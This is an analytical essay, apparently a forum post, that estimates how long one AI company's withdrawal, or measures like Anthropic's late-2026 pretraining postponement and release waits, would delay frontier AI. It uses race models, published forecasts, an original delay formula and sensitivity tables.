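This calculation leaves out spillovers. If all developers learn of each step as soon as one of them makes it, and then start on the next, each step takes 50% longer with two developers than with three. Losing one of three developers would then delay a capability that was a year away by six months, and one that was four years away by two years. If the developers partly duplicate each other's work (σ = 0.5), the six-month delay falls to 2.7 months.

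Complete sharing would also change how hard companies work. Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies share much less, so they still have a reason to race.

The estimated delay for the same three developers can thus be 11 days or six months, depending on how much they learn from one another. Their lags aren't enough to determine how much they learn, because companies that share everything also stay close together.

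## Existing estimates and a worked calculation

The race models use success rates that had to be invented. In late 2026, forecasters also calculated delays for actual measures, including those Anthropic had just adopted. All of these measures are milder than a full withdrawal, so the results can't be used directly as estimates of the delay a withdrawal would cause.

### Anthropic's slowdown of November 2026

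On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining by at least six weeks. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. It planned to spend the six weeks mainly on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

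*Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects and put off some product launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The same announcement included the 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

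The release pause probably delays the frontier least, since the frontier includes unreleased models, though customers may notice the pause most. It would delay the frontier only if the lost revenue or feedback slowed later research. The postponement, the staff moves and the 14-day wait all affect research directly.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay could have set the frontier back more than it would have alone. In the earlier example, a rival three weeks behind limited the effect of a six-week postponement to three weeks. If the rival is also delayed by six weeks, the frontier slips by the full six, unless a third company gets there first.

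ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, so the rise may have had other causes, but it is some evidence that a company can carry out a short, partial slowdown without losing its investors' support.

### What forecasters have calculated

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model. Besides the postponement itself, they cover waiting periods like Anthropic's and limits on the share of its compute that a company may use for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to impose such a waiting period on all frontier companies, initially for 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the compute share to 15 percent from January 2027.

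| Measure | Capability delayed | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
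| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. In his table of milestones, AI research counts as fully automated once AI is as good at it as the best people. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that progress is far faster than it has been historically.

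The figures for the 60–90-day wait are deliberately generous. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A law that took a year to pass, or that exempted minor updates, would achieve less. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They published it quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

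### Why the modelled delays are short

The AI Futures Project's model centers on a feedback loop. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and as they improve they do more of it, which leads to still better systems. One important quantity is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging their results. The AI's research taste improves as the field progresses, while compute grows on a fixed schedule.

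Postponing one training run barely interrupts this loop. Researchers keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, with the help of their existing models, and the run then uses whatever they have found. This is presumably why a six-week postponement delays progress by only two or three days.

A waiting period weakens the loop a little in every cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that new models double the speed of research every four months. Researchers who must use a 14-day-old model then work at 92 percent of the speed they could reach with the newest one, and those with a 60-day-old model work at 71 percent. If progress accelerates until the speed doubles every two months, the 14-day wait leaves them at 85 percent, so the same rule slows research more as the loop gets faster. In the table, each day of waiting delays the full automation of AI research by about a day but delays superintelligence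 by more than two days.

The compute limit instead reduces an input to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research would have to cut its research compute by more than three-quarters to get down to 15 percent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo would prefer to have both kinds of rule, since a compute limit slows research immediately and a waiting period does more later on.

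In this estimate, even such a drastic cut in compute delays frontier AI by only about a year. That is not necessarily the upper limit for one company's exit, even though the exit would remove only a third of the compute if three equal companies did all the frontier research. An exit can deprive rivals of ideas or give them extra staff and chips, whereas a limit on compute leaves every company's researchers at work and learning from one another.

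None of these calculations models a company's withdrawal, because the companies concerned all continue some capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a whole country or internationally. Its main subject is therefore a common slowdown, in which no unrestrained American rival could take over.

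The model has also been wrong recently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version gave the current rate of progress a chance of under 4 percent. The update offers several possible explanations but no firm conclusion. The model may still be a reasonable guide to the relative size of these delays, since an error in the overall speed affects the dates with and without a measure in similar ways. I would be wary of treating "37 days" as more exact than "about a month".

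The only figure for three leading developers stopping together is a forum participant's guess of a five to ten year delay, at least five times the effect of the compute limit. The two estimates may be consistent, because followers with far fewer chips would have to do all the frontier research themselves, but the guess isn't based on a model.

### A worked calculation

A simple formula can combine the main influences on how long one company's withdrawal would delay frontier AI. The formula is an original illustration rather than a published estimate, and its inputs are assumptions.

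Let L be the rival's lag in months when the leader stops, and T the number of months the leader would still have needed to reach the capability. Let *s* be the fraction of its speed that the rival loses without the leader, and *g* the fraction it gains from the leader's former staff and chips. Before the withdrawal, the rival progresses at the same speed as the leader, L months behind. It therefore has T + L months of progress to make, at (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) times its old speed:

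delay = (T + L) / [(1 − s)(1 + g)] − T

The table gives the results for a capability that was a year away (T = 12) and a rival three months behind (L = 3).

| s | g | Rival's new speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 3 months |
| 20% | 0 | 80% | 6.75 months |
| 0 | 10% | 110% | 1.6 months |
| 20% | 10% | 88% | 5 months |

If the rival speeds up by 25 percent, it makes 15 months of progress in 12, and the delay disappears. If it speeds up by more, the capability arrives sooner than it would have if the leader had carried on.

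Three months is about twice the median lag between the American leaders' public releases. An *s* of 20 percent is probably also high for an American rival, since the earlier estimate of 12 to 27 percent used a generous guess about how many methods a rival takes from the leader. The loss of competitive pressure could raise *s*.

The 10 percent for *g* corresponds to a shutdown in which each of two equal rivals hires half the company's researchers but gets none of its chips. With chips and labour equally important and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a rival with 50 percent more researchers produces 20 percent more research. If λ, the parameter for duplicated work, is 0.5, its progress speeds up by about 10 percent. If the rivals also split the company's chips equally, each has 50 percent more chips and researchers and speeds up by about 22 percent. In that case, with *s* at 20 percent,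 the delay falls from 5 months to 3.3, and with *s* at zero it falls to about a week.

If the company halts frontier development but keeps its staff employed and its chips busy with other work, *g* is close to zero, and the delay is 6.75 months if *s* is 20 percent. On these assumptions, a company that wanted to slow the frontier would delay it roughly twice as long by keeping its staff and chips as by closing and letting its rivals have both.

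The formula unrealistically applies both effects from the first day. A rival might keep its full speed for the first three months, because it can study the leader's last model until it has matched it. The benefit of new staff and chips might take six months to appear. With those starting dates, the delay is 4.9 months instead of 5 when *s* is 20 percent and *g* is 10 percent. The two corrections nearly cancel out here, but they would not for a capability only a few months away.

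The race models provide another check. If developers share every step immediately, no one has a lead, so L is zero. When one of three equal developers leaves, the other two progress at two-thirds of the old speed, so *s* is a third. For a capability a year away, the formula then gives a delay of six months, the same as the earlier calculation.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The next table varies the lag, the distance to the capability and the rival's new speed. All the delays are in months.

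| Lag (L) | Time to capability (T) | 80% speed | 88% speed | 100% speed | 110% speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 12 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 12.8 | 8.3 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The lag matters most when a capability is close, but the rival's speed matters far more when it is three years away. At that distance, a drop in the rival's speed from 110 to 80 percent moves the result from two weeks early to more than a year late. A rival three months behind needs to speed up by 25 percent to cancel the delay to a capability a year away, but by only about 8 percent if the capability is three years away.

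The lag is the only input that outsiders can measure even roughly. Nobody has measured *s* or *g* for an AI company. With a lag of three months and a capability a year away, each percentage point of speed changes the delay by four or five days, so a ten-point error changes it by about as much as the median lag between the American leaders.

Forecasts of T differ widely too. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep the AI systems that do its research than a team of the world's best human researchers. Their individual methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

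In *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin shows how much of this depends on a single assumption about how fast AI improves at two kinds of research taste. One is predicting which small experiments will also work at scale, which AI can practise because the results are easy to check. The other is telling whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, ronbodkin's model predicts that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast at the second, the predicted date moves to February 2029.

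Measured from December 2026, T is therefore 6 months in one version and 26 in the other. With a three-month lag and a rival at 88 percent of its old speed, the delay is 4.2 months in the first case and 7 in the second. A 20-month difference in dates thus changes the delay by less than 3 months. People who disagree strongly about when powerful AI will arrive can still largely agree about how much one company's exit would delay it, as long as they agree about what happens to its rivals.

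The formula can also be used to test the forum guess about a joint halt. The best remaining developers would be Chinese, perhaps six months behind. For a capability a year away, a five-year delay means they take six years to make 18 months of progress, or 25 percent of the leaders' old speed. A ten-year delay requires 14 percent. For a capability three years away, the figures are 44 and 27 percent. Followers with so few chips and nobody to learn from could conceivably slow down that much at first, but they would have to stay that slow for most of a decade while building more data centres and better chips. That seems unlikely without further restrictions.

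### If the company would not have come first

The calculation assumes that the withdrawing company would have come first, which nobody can know in advance when three leaders are closely matched. If the company had a one-in-three chance of coming first, and its exit didn't change its rivals' speed, the average delay would be a third of three months, or one month.

If the exit does change their speed, it also matters when a rival would have won anyway. A rival that was due to reach the capability in 12 months needs 12/0.88 months, or about 13.6, if it slows to 88 percent. The delay is then 1.6 months, even though the departed company would have lost. Averaging over both possibilities gives

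(1/3 × 5) + (2/3 × 1.6) ≈ 2.8 months

The same method gives an average delay of about 4.3 months for a halt in which the rivals lose 20 percent of their speed and gain nothing. For a shutdown in which they lose nothing and become 10 percent faster, it puts the capability's arrival about five days earlier on average. A shutdown by a company that isn't clearly ahead could therefore leave the date unchanged or make it slightly earlier, if its rivals depended little on its ideas and hired its staff quickly.

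A company confident of its lead should use a higher probability. But Anthropic can see its own unreleased models and not OpenAI's or Google's, so it too would be guessing. The lead has changed hands so often that a company ahead today may have little more than a one-in-three chance of being first to something a year or two away.

### Faster research with AI's help

AI now speeds up AI research, which complicates both L and T. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR based its estimate on 11 weeks of work by a small team, which studied internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

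METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubling of Anthropic's pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

The estimate is very uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could learn something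 valuable from this evidence, which is a reason to expect a larger *g* if Anthropic closed and its staff took that knowledge elsewhere.

The effect on the delay depends on who gets the speed-up. If every developer becomes twice as fast at once, both L and T halve, and so does the delay, from 5 months to 2.5 in the central example.

Developers may instead speed up only as their own models improve. A rival three months behind then gets each improvement in its tools three months after the leader did, which shortens the wait for the capability but not the lag. If T falls to six months and L stays at three, the delay with a rival at 88 percent speed is 4.2 months. This seems to me the most natural reading of the feedback loop, although a rival can shorten its lag by using another company's released model for its research.

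The delay would be far longer if only the leader had sped up. Suppose Anthropic would reach some capability in 12 months at its new speed, and its closest rival is three months behind and half as fast. Even with *s* and *g* at zero, the rival needs 30 months, so the delay is 18 months. But a rival that is half as fast falls another three months behind every six months, and Google's and OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show no sign of that. The acceleration could be too recent to show up in public releases, but the simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Google have sped up too.

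### How long a useful delay must be

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock, who quote this passage, point out that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much extra time.

One company's exit would probably not delay frontier AI by a year. In the example where the rival is three months behind and the capability is a year away, the rival would have to slow by 37.5 percent, after counting any staff and chips it gains. If it is six weeks behind, it would have to slow by 44 percent. A joint halt by the American leaders would come much closer to doing so. If the best follower is six months behind, it would have to slow by only a quarter for a one-year delay and by half for a two-year delay.

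Lifland thinks even a two-year slowdown would be too short. He thinks it would take "many years" to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

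The disagreement also affects how each would value a delay of a few months. If safety improves steadily with time, five months is worth something by itself, though less than half of Amodei's lower figure. On Lifland's view, the delay's main value would be political. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants to use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.
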